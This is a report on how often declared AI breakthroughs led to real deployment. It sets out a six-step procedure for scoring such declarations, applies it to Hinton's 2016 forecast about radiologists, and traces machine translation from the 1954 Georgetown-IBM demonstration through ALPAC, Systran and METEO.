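# How often declared AI breakthroughs were followed by real deployment: speech, translation, self-driving, protein folding and robotics

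## What it means to declare a breakthrough, and what lies between a result and its use

A breakthrough declaration in artificial intelligence (AI) is a public statement, with a known date, that a branch of the field is solved, has reached human level or is about to enter wide use. Researchers, companies and journalists have made such declarations since the 1950s. Some declared systems went into daily use within months, others took decades, and a few of the promised products never came. This report examines how often real deployment followed and how long it took.

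The cases come from five branches of AI. Speech recognition turns spoken words into text, and machine translation turns text in one human language into text in another. A self-driving car has to steer, brake and find its way through traffic without a human driver. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Protein structure prediction means computing that shape from the order of the amino acids. Robotics, the broadest of the five, involves getting machines to move about and handle physical objects in factories, warehouses and homes.

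Declarations about new technology are common and often come in clusters. In 2016 Ford, BMW and Volvo all named 2021 as the year for their driverless cars, and nearly three dozen companies were working on the technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*. The three matching dates were probably not independent pieces of evidence, since all three carmakers could see the same research and each other's announcements.

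How much a declaration should change a forecast depends on how often people make such declarations when deployment is near, divided by how often they make them when it is not. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of use within five years at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4, and such declarations are twice as common when deployment is near as when it is not. The odds become 2 to 4, and the chance rises to one in three. If companies make such declarations equally often in both cases, the ratio is one and the forecast should not change.

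Nobody seems to have measured that ratio for AI. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy over decades, wrote that the lag between new applications and their spread needed more empirical work. Forecasters can expect AI to gain an ability much later than it does and still expect people to use it too early. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) writes that betting markets expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers, in 2035. A mathematician working with an Anthropic model, he reports, proved it weeks after that forecast. He also describes companies in which teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI while the organisation around them struggles to benefit.

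### What people declare, and on what evidence

Some declarations are about a method. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) presented the company's program of that name as a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology, predicting the shapes of proteins. The same day, the organisers of CASP, the contest in which AlphaFold had done so well, published their own press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), whose title moved from the method to its consequences. Declarations often combine the two, but the two claims are best assessed separately because the program's ability to predict protein shapes could be checked in 2020, while the revolution in medical research was a forecast.

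Other declarations compare a system with people. Human parity is the claim that a system scores as well as people on a stated test, though it may not do their job as well. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam for lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor think we learn remarkably little about the practice of law from this score, because the exam relies heavily on memorised legal knowledge, where language models are strong, and neglects practical skills that are much harder to test.

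Some declarations announce a future product. Ford's press release of 16 August 2016, reprinted by Electrek (2016), announced the company's "intent" to have a high-volume vehicle for ride sharing in 2021 at SAE level 4, meaning a car that needs no human driver within set limits of place and conditions. Ford backed the plan by expanding a research laboratory in Silicon Valley and investing $75 million in Velodyne, a maker of laser sensors, as Korosec (2016) reported in *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*. The budget and date show what Ford planned, but a forecaster has to assess separately what the technology could already do.

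Evidence for a breakthrough may come from a demonstration, a benchmark or a blind test, and these deserve very different amounts of trust. A demonstration shows a system on inputs or in conditions its makers chose. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a perfect demonstration ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, in a car from the project that became Waymo. He came away thinking the product was very close. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with agreed scoring, such as a collection of coding tasks, and developers commonly run it themselves. In a blind test, outsiders set and score cases the makers have not seen. For example, every two years the organisers of CASP hand out proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein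 Structures* reported that AlphaFold outperformed around 100 other teams at CASP in 2020.

Developers can badly mislead themselves when no outsiders check their work. The medical software company Epic built a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed highly accurate in Epic's internal validation. In hospitals, Narayanan and Kapoor write, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the developers had given the program part of the answer, which nobody would have when a prediction was needed.

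### From a result to routine use

Routine use begins when people outside the developing team use a system repeatedly for the real task, in operation or for pay. Engineers often measure how close a technology is to that point with NASA's nine technology readiness levels, which *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) applied to AI for the European Commission. Levels 1 to 4 are laboratory work. At levels 5 and 6 engineers test the system in an environment that resembles the real one, and from level 7 they run it in the real environment.

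Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that narrow systems reach high readiness levels while general ones stay low. A readiness level therefore means little unless the operating limits are stated with it, meaning the places, weather, vocabulary, languages or object types within which a system is allowed or able to work. A driverless train can be ready for an underground line but far from ready for the general railway. The researchers left cost, regulation and public acceptance out of their assessment, but anyone forecasting use has to consider them.

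Reliability on rare cases is the hardest step to judge from a demonstration. A single ride is unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 miles. Karpathy describes the work as a "march of nines", in which a 90% success rate is the first nine, 99% the second and 99.9% the third. In his experience each nine takes the same amount of work, even though it removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. Patel, in the same conversation, put the human standard at one mistake every 400,000 miles, which is between five and six nines if counted by the mile. At Tesla's pace, a car that had one nine at its first demonstration would need another eight to twelve years to reach that standard. This estimate is crude, because a mile is an arbitrary unit and Karpathy was vague about his own numbers, but it shows how a car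 can complete a flawless demonstration a decade before it is reliable enough to be a product.

Safety risks slow deployment further, because developers learn from a system's use but cannot allow much use while it still performs badly. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars spent more than two decades repeating a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, because safety limited how many more roads they could try each time. Developers can deploy a system earlier with human backup, meaning people who correct, rescue or remotely assist it, but this adds wage costs and makes the system look more independent than it is.

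Even a reliable system has to fit into work that people already do another way. The standard historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who installed one gained little at first, and the benefits did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor follow, the gains came from laying out factories around the production line and from new ways of organising, hiring and training workers. Something similar may be happening now. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that businesses are spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their workers and that most have not figured out what to do next.

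Cost can stop a system at any point. Besides the purchase price, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count data, expert knowledge, human oversight and computing. Regulation matters most where mistakes injure people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, and they would like people to work on making the trials faster. Liability is a related obstacle, because a cautious buyer waits until the maker, operator and insurer have agreed who pays when the system does harm.

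Physical systems also need factories and suppliers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, argues that this has become much easier because makers of other products have driven down the price of parts, including cameras and motion sensors from smartphones, strong motors and batteries from electric scooters, and three-dollar processors from household appliances. Customers also need support once they are using the product. In 2026 a Waymo car in San Francisco failed to take Brooks to his house as the app had promised, and dropped him somewhere else after he had spent over 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

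Software can skip manufacture almost entirely, because another copy costs nothing to make if the machines to run it already exist. Where mistakes do little harm, as in a rough translation of a web page, it can also skip some of the nines of reliability and most of the regulation. Karpathy exempts casual coding from the need for such reliability, but not serious production code, where one error may leak the personal data of millions of people. Software still has to be integrated, and a company that can download a program in a minute may need years to change its habits.

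Large-scale use here means that a system handles at least a tenth of a task's volume or has tens of millions of regular users, though any such threshold is a convention. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) looked for an agreed definition of widespread use and found that researchers used 10%, 20%, 25% and other thresholds. The choice can determine whether a technology counts as widely used. In August 2024, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults, well over 100 million people, used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. It had probably reached large-scale use by number of users, although many used it rarely, but its share of work was far below a tenth.

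### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory and has spent much of his career starting robot companies. In August 2026, he gave figures for the whole process from idea to economic change in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*.

| Time scale | Brooks's figure | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| New research ideas, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, sixty years in the making before today's language models |
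| Hype | None given | "AI agents", absent from San Francisco's bus advertisements in mid-2025 and all over them a year later |
| Deployment at scale, from a well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix and Linux; self-driving cars |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of deployment at scale | Electrification, commercial air travel, container shipping |

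He complains that forecasters jump from one scale to another. Once a laboratory method works, a gold rush often follows, with a major improvement every six months or so. People see that pace, hear the hype, and expect deployment to move at the same speed and the world economy to follow in one, two or ten years.

The warning is sound, but the figures are less precise than they look. Brooks does not say how he chose his examples. For Linux he counts from 1991 to 2012, when Microsoft adopted it, but by then it was already running on a great many web servers and every Android phone, so a count of users would have given a shorter time. For self-driving he starts with a talk he attended in 1987, about a car that the engineer Ernst Dickmanns had got to drive itself on a freeway near Munich. That car was a demonstration, far from the engineered product at which he is supposed to start counting deployment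 time. His scheme has no separate time scale for the years between a good demonstration and a sound product, the years of Karpathy's nines.

The same thing happens in an earlier post by Brooks, *Deployment at scale takes decades*. He recalls a 1985 paper in which he helped invent a way for a robot to map its surroundings while tracking its own position. The method took about thirty years to become practical. But the paper contained no experiments, and hundreds of researchers spent most of those years getting the method to work, so research accounts for at least as much of the delay as deployment does.

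Gross and colleagues checked this more systematically by tracing 13 energy and consumer technologies from the first laboratory test to widespread use, which they defined as 20% of the peak number in use. The median time was 32 years, with a range from 20 for the flat-screen LCD television to 69 for the car. The median was 18 years from invention to market and also 18 from market to widespread use, though the video recorder took only 8 years for the second stage. These technologies did take decades, but once on sale, hardware has spread somewhat faster than Brooks allows. None of the 13 was an AI system. The researchers also deliberately excluded failed technologies, so a forecaster who uses their medians has to account separately for the chance that a technology never reaches widespread use.

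Brooks also has a commercial interest. He founded iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024), and he writes that his current company depends on the mapping method. The makers of the humanoid robots he dismisses as hype compete with his company for investors, if not for customers. He is more positive about robots in general, and in his 2025 talk he called this a golden age for deploying them.

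In a comment on the August essay, a reader asked whether the cycles might be getting shorter, perhaps ten years now instead of twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that everyone in his examples had made it too. He may be right, but he relied on the same hand-picked examples, and finding out would require counting cases chosen by a stated rule.

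## How to score a declaration against what happened later

Declarations need to be scored by a fixed procedure, or the person counting will judge some speakers more leniently than others. The procedure has six steps: find the original statement, write down what it promised, set the thresholds for use, record when the system met them, classify the result, and note which method produced it. Radiology, the medical specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans, is a good worked example because it lies outside the five fields in this report and the final deadline of its most famous forecast passed in October 2026.

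### What the speaker promised

On 27 October 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on a conference panel at the University of Toronto's business school, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, would do better than radiologists, then added, "It might be ten years". The date comes from the conference's organiser, Creative Destruction Lab, and the fullest wording from *Is the Singularity Near?*, an essay by a mostly retired radiologist.

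The first step is to find the original words, speaker and date, because later versions leave parts out. In October 2016, Hinton gave his prediction five years, then added that it might take ten. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of predictions, cuts the quotation before the ten years and lists the predicted arrival as 2021. The New Republic kept the extra sentence. When a speaker names two dates, it is best to score against both, which for Hinton are October 2021 and October 2026. The earlier date tests the confident claim, and the later one keeps the scorer from declaring a failure too soon.

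Many declarations name no date. For those, the deadline is ten years after the statement. This convention is strict for hardware, since Gross and colleagues found a median of 18 years between first sale and widespread use. But someone who says a product is about to enter daily life is promising it sooner than that.

It also helps to note what the speaker knew and controlled. Ford could at least decide what its factories would build, but Hinton didn't run any hospitals. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his prescription that medical schools should stop training people for it. Gans argues that Hinton's expertise covered the prediction but not many of the things the prescription depended on.

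In the second step the scorer writes down the task, the operating limits and the deadline, plainly enough for a stranger to check. Hinton's few sentences contain or imply three claims:

- Deep learning will read scans better than radiologists do.
- Hospitals and clinics will use it.
- It will replace radiologists, so that nobody needs to train new ones.

He stated no operating limits, such as a disease, a type of scan or a country, so the literal claim covers all of radiology. This may seem a harsh way to score an offhand remark, but speakers can state limits if they want a narrower test.

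People often redefine the task afterwards. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. He may well have meant that, but a fair scorer would treat image analysis as a separate claim and keep the original unchanged. Critics also change the task. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of roughly 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area alongside the forecast, but technologists perform the scans, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret them. A scorer can catch this mistake by comparing the task in the verdict with the task in the original statement and looking for words that appear in only one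 of them.

### When use began, and how much of it

The third step is to set the thresholds for routine and large-scale use before looking at outcomes, because someone who picks them after seeing the figures can get almost any verdict.

Medical researchers routinely guard against this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women received breast screening either with AI support or with the standard reading by two radiologists. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round. The researchers had decided that AI support would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above the standard one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95%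 confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support passed because the upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although the press release carried by ecancer described a 12% reduction.

Someone scoring old declarations cannot be so strict, because they already know roughly what happened. They can apply the same thresholds to every case, and check whether any verdict changes when the threshold of 10% of the task's volume is moved to 5% or 25%.

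The score also depends on the unit used to measure deployment. Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. That figure does not measure the share of scans read with AI, because a radiologist who runs one program once a week counts the same as one who runs several all day.

In the fourth step, the scorer dates each threshold from operating records, such as counts of scans read, rides sold or regular users. Announcements and permits are poor substitutes. The most quoted permits in radiology come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale. In 2016 only 25 AI radiology products were on the American market, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). By the end of March 2026 the FDA's list had 1,524 AI devices, 1,164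 of them for radiology, according to the imaging vendor RT Medical. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the total for all of medicine above 1,600 by September.

Those figures don't count the hospitals that bought a device or the patients who benefited from one. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward from a planned start. Three had been tested on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

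Scorers can also mistake a pilot for deployment. The Swedish trial involved a great many women in an ordinary screening programme, but it took place at only four sites and enrolment ended in December 2022. It is good evidence that the arrangement works, but we can infer little from it about whether Swedish hospitals kept using it. Scorers usually make this mistake when a source names partners, sites or funding but gives no figures for use after the pilot.

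German breast screening comes closer to a proper record of use. In a June 2026 press release, the Berlin company Vara (2026) said it powered more than half of the national programme. If so, AI is well past a tenth of the volume for this task in Germany. But "powered" is vague and the company has an obvious interest in the number, so figures from the programme itself would be better. The release also shows only that Vara had passed a tenth by June 2026, so the date to record is "no later than 2026".

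The scorer should record any human backup alongside the date, because people disagree about how much backup a system can have and still fulfil the promise. For example, they disagree about whether a robotaxi with remote helpers is driverless.

### Classing the result

The fifth step puts each claim into one of four classes on a stated scoring date.

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| On time | The promised task reached the promised level of use by the deadline |
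| Late | It reached that level after the deadline |
| Delivered in narrower form | People routinely use the system, but only for part of the task or within tighter operating limits than the speaker promised |
| Not yet | Nobody routinely uses the system even for a narrower version of the task |

A declaration in any class but the first counts as premature once its deadline has passed. If the deadline is still ahead and the promised use has not arrived, the declaration stays open and is not counted. The narrower class is the easiest to abuse because almost any failed product leaves something useful behind, so the scorer should say exactly which part of the task people got.

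The sixth step is to note whether the declared method or a later one led to deployment. If a later one did, the original result was no evidence that deployment was near, even if the forecast came true. Hinton named the right method, deep learning. Software had marked suspicious areas on mammograms since the 2000s, as Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026) recounts, and deep learning then added risk scores.

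### Three verdicts on one forecast

Hinton's first claim, that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists, is about ability, so it should be scored on performance on real cases from outside the laboratory. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI system with the first human reader on nearly 116,000 cases from five screening services. The AI system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the human reader, but it would have recalled 65 women per 1,000 for further tests, against 55.

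But breast screening is a small part of radiology. Most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of image, according to an essay by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes, and a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest share of a day's work. Accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a model moves to a different hospital, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of the same essay. So by October 2026 AI had fulfilled this claim in a narrower form. In 2021 a scorer could have cited benchmark wins going back to 2017, but those deserve less trust.

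The Swedish trial is strong evidence that AI is useful in a clinic, but it does not settle this claim, because it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. The AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers and colleagues report that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard reading, and that both had a specificity of 98.5%, the share of healthy women who got the all-clear.

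Use in clinics arrived on time if the test is routine use by October 2026, but that test was easy because clinics could already buy 25 such products when Hinton spoke. Large-scale use is harder to score. German breast screening has probably reached it, but nobody seems to have published the share of all scans that AI helps to read. The entry for radiology as a whole should therefore be "unknown" rather than "not yet".

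AI has not yet replaced radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives 38,306 in practice in 2022, up about 12% since 2010. The two growth rates cover different years and perhaps different groups of doctors. Hospitals offered 1,241 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2026, about 3% more than the year before, according to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026*. Fewer people applied than at the peak in 2023, but hospitals still filled 97.6% of the positions.

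These numbers are enough to settle the claim about replacement, but they are weak evidence of how well AI reads scans. Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, by Mousa's figures. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI support cut screen-reading work by 44% in an interim analysis of the Swedish trial. If AI saved as much on every kind of scan, which is unlikely because screening is unusually repetitive, it would free 0.44 × 0.36, or about 16%, of a radiologist's working time. Imaging volume has also grown faster than the number of radiologists, according to the ACR. Hospitals could therefore hire more radiologists while AI took over a substantial share of the reading.

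A verdict of "not yet" is easily mistaken for "never", so the scorer should date it and say what would overturn it. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and writes that, since this one is alive, we should be more confident that AI will not displace people, though he grants that the signal is imperfect. But a live canary is evidence only about the air today. In September 2026, weeks before Hinton's outer deadline, Vara received the first European clearance for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one radiologist still has to read all the others. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal, so the affected share could be large, although the software will not classify every normal mammogram as clearly normal. The clearance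 is only a permit, so it does not change the class. Records of clinics routinely reporting scans without a radiologist would overturn the verdict.

Hinton has since said that he underestimated the time by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. That would turn his five years into about fifteen and move the date to about 2031. The scorer should enter the new date as a separate declaration and keep the original deadline, because a prediction could never be scored as wrong if the speaker could keep extending it.

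### What a dated forecast has to specify

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) provides one outside standard for judging the scoring procedure. Costa tried to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones and concluded that the public record could not support such forecasts without strong extra assumptions. He wanted to relate the computing power used in training to what models can do, but only seven of the 62 AI systems in his sample had both an estimate of training computation and a "time horizon" from the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

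Costa also compared the scores of seven systems before and after METR revised its test, using a logarithmic scale. If the revision had only multiplied every score by the same factor, the slope of the line relating old scores to new ones would be 1, but he found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, a system that scored twice as high as another on the old test would score about 2.3 times as high on the new one (2^1.206 ≈ 2.3). A forecaster who joined the two series without a correction could mistake a change in the test for faster progress.

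Costa used this to list six things that anyone making a dated forecast should report. He meant them for forecasts of AI's abilities, but most also apply to scoring declarations about use.

| Costa's requirement | How the six steps compare |
|---|---|
| The target, the population and the exact quantity | Good, provided the scorer also names the country |
| The benchmark, its version and a link between versions | Partial: the thresholds stay fixed, but companies may change how they count users |
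| The exact model, tools, judge and computing budget | Partial: the scorer notes the method and human backup, but few declarations name a version |
| Joint data on predictor and outcome, and an account of what is missing | Weak: many products left no usage records |
| The origin of the evidence, links between sources and independent repeats | Absent without an extra rule |
| A test on past cases under rules fixed in advance | Absent |

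Missing records are a serious problem because they are unlikely to be missing at random. A company with millions of customers advertises the fact, while one that closes may publish nothing. Scoring a declaration as "unknown" avoids a false verdict, but if too many failures are scored that way, the record will still look better than it was.

The extra rule for sources is to count reports that share an origin as one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes three planned analyses of the Swedish trial, each with different participants and outcomes. Citing all three as separate successes would count one trial, with one AI system in one country, three times. Costa found the same problem in his own record, where 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from a single METR programme.

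The missing test on past cases is harder to supply. Costa wants forecasters to use proper scoring rules, which give people the best expected score when they state their honest probability. The simplest rule squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so a forecaster who gave 90% to something that did not happen scores 0.81. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. But most speakers never state a probability. Hinton's "completely obvious" sounds like at least 95%, but he doubled the deadline in the next sentence. A scorer can use the four classes to check whether he was right, but not how well he judged his own uncertainty. A scorer can still look for patterns in half of the cases and test them on the other half.

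Scoring each case carefully does not make up for a bad selection of cases. *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* is a forum post whose writer knew of only one, his forecast about radiologists. People remember that one partly because it went wrong. Suppose that 60 of 100 declarations come true and 40 fail, and that people later remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, which have become ordinary products. They will recall 20 failures and 6 successes, and conclude that 77% of declarations fail when the true figure is 40%. A list of failed predictions shows this bias when the person presenting it cannot say how they found the cases, or has no dull successes to compare them with. The best remedy is to select cases by a rule, such as taking every AI declaration that one newspaper printed in a given year. A count of the best-known declarations can describe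 those cases accurately, but its failure rate is not a safe estimate for the next announcement.

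## Machine translation: the 1954 demonstration, neural translation in 2016 and the parity claim of 2018

Machine translation is a good test of the scoring rules because the exact words of its most famous forecast survive. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, then predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact" (IBM press release, *701 Translator*, 1954).

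Dostert's two dates set the deadlines at January 1957 and January 1959. He also cautioned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out, and he expected the work to begin with separate dictionaries for each technical field. He called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. Newspapers printed both the cautions and the dates. The machine translation historian John Hutchins (1994) reprinted the front-page New York Times story in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*. In that story, an IBM director said the company would now design a special translating machine, to be ready in three to five years.

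### Six rules and 250 words

The program had a dictionary of about 250 Russian stems and endings. Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that each entry had one or two English equivalents and three numerical codes. The first code selected one of six rules, and the rules selected for neighbouring words checked the other two codes.

The program split the word *ugla*, "of an angle", into the stem *ugl-*, which had the equivalents "coal" and "angle", and the ending *-a*. The stem's first code, 121, made the program check the next entry for 221 or 222. It found 222 on the ending, so it chose the second equivalent, "angle". The ending's own code, 131, then made it check the stem for a 23. There was none, so it chose the equivalent "of" and moved it in front, giving "of angle". The other rules worked similarly. One swapped a pair of words, so that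 *gyeneral mayor* became "major general", and another just copied the English word across.

This worked well on the chosen sentences, but only because Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin had fitted the dictionary to them. The rules could look only at adjacent items and choose between at most two translations. Garvin had stored "is determined" as a single unit, so the program never had to work out a verb form. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negation or a subordinate clause. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, as in "They obtain iron out of ore". With a bigger dictionary, the program could have handled more sentences like these. About twenty were on other subjects, including law and military affairs. These impressed the journalists most, but Hutchins concludes that they depended on dictionary entries made specifically for the demonstration.

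Dostert estimated that translating scientific literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules. He had no real basis for this number, because nobody had tried the program on a sentence its makers had not chosen. His group got money for a full project in June 1956, studied the 1954 codes for a few months and abandoned them. By January 1957, Dostert's earlier deadline, four teams at Georgetown were each trying a different approach.

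### What ALPAC measured

The US government funded machine translation generously for a decade. In 1964 three of its agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to assess the results. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text with no human translation or editing. It concluded that there had been no such translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect.

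Its best evidence was a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. Readers worked on Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's system, and that output corrected by a human editor. The table compares readers of the two machine versions with readers of the human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension level |
|---|---|---|---|
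| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers clearly got something out of the raw text. Editing helped, although in the earth sciences it hardly improved comprehension.

The economic case was worse. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, against $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for translations that experts judged better. English needs more words than Russian, so the real difference was somewhat smaller. Machine-translated documents also took an average of 109 days to come back, mostly because of editing, production and queues between the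 steps.

ALPAC also doubted that there was a shortage of translators. The low-cost translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The committee recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, along with practical work on evaluating translations, speeding up human translators and giving them machine aids. It had seen such aids work well in Germany, where translators took 66% longer on average without a computer-made glossary of the terms in their text.

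Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the translations were poor and that scepticism was justified. He mainly criticises the committee for considering only the US government and military's need for translations from Russian. It ignored commerce and industry, which were beginning to need translation between many languages, and American research fell behind while work continued in Europe and Japan. He slightly overstates how narrow the report was, since the German glossaries were for English texts, but he is right about whose demand the committee counted. A surplus of Russian translators in Washington is weak evidence of whether a Canadian weather office or a European exporter could use machine translation.

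He also objects to how ALPAC compared later systems with the 1954 demonstration. ALPAC printed recent output from four systems next to sentences from 1954 and remarked that the older ones were more readable. The demonstration, which had first made translation look too easy, thus made real progress look like decline twelve years later. Its program had been built for those sentences, while the later ones had to translate an article on space biology, and two of the four were still experimental.

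### The systems people used anyway

While ALPAC was at work, a machine was already translating Russian for the Air Force every day. According to the National Academies' *Machine Translation at the Foreign Technology Division, U.S. Air Force Systems Command*, the IBM Mark II system became fully operational in Ohio in February 1964. It was a small operation, costing $270,000 between March and early October 1964, according to ALPAC's accounts. That rate comes to about $460,000 a year, roughly 3.5% of the $13 million the government was spending on translation.

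It was replaced by Systran, a commercial system developed by Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown project. Toma (1976) dates the Air Force's first use of Systran to 1969, and Hutchins (2014) dates it to 1970. The European Commission installed Systran in 1976. Slocum (1984) points out that the US government had by then stopped funding all research projects in the field, but its agencies kept using the systems because they had no other way to get information from Russian sources so quickly.

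The Air Force's users wanted something different from what ALPAC had tested. *Machine Translation in the USAF* (Bostad, 1986) describes several hundred engineers and scientists who knew their subjects well and mainly needed to find out what a document contained. The system translated 50,000 to 60,000 Russian pages a year for them. A program marked likely errors, such as unknown words and rearranged phrases, and editors corrected only those places, about 20% of the text. Readers could return a translation for heavier editing, but did so in only about 1% of cases. Bostad worked for the organisation that ran the system and reports no test of accuracy, so the low return rate is weak evidence of quality, though better evidence that the translations were good enough for their readers.

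People still did most official translation. *FBIS Seminar on Machine Translation* (Hays and Mathias, 1976) summarises a meeting at which the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service's representative said it was translating nearly 100 million words a year, all of it by people. The Air Force system later produced about 15 million words a year, assuming 250 to 300 words a page.

Canada had the clearest success. A translator who worked on weather bulletins suggested that they might suit a machine because they were repetitive and narrow in scope, and a group at the University of Montreal built a system called METEO to translate them from English to French. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) dates METEO's regular use from 25 May 1977. METEO's grammar covered only the language of forecasts, in which nearly every sentence describes a weather condition, sometimes followed by a change to another one.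 If a sentence contained an unknown word or an ambiguous construction, METEO left it for a human translator.

The weather office had 18,000 words to translate a day. It sent 11,000 of them to METEO, which translated about 80% without help. That was about 8,800 words, or almost half of the office's work, which passes the one-tenth threshold for large-scale use if the task is defined as translating Canadian weather forecasts. But METEO's roughly three million words were about 1% of the 276 million that the government's Translation Bureau translated in 1981–82.

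The same group then tried a harder task, and the result shows how much METEO's success depended on its subject. In 1976 the Bureau asked the group for a system to translate the maintenance manuals of a patrol aircraft, which reportedly ran to some 90 million words. *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation* (Macklovitch, 1984) describes a successful public demonstration on the aircraft's hydraulics manuals in March 1979 and an independent evaluation a year later. In the evaluation, the system produced no output for about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries. Including the time people spent revising its output and filling the gaps, it cost 18.3 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation.

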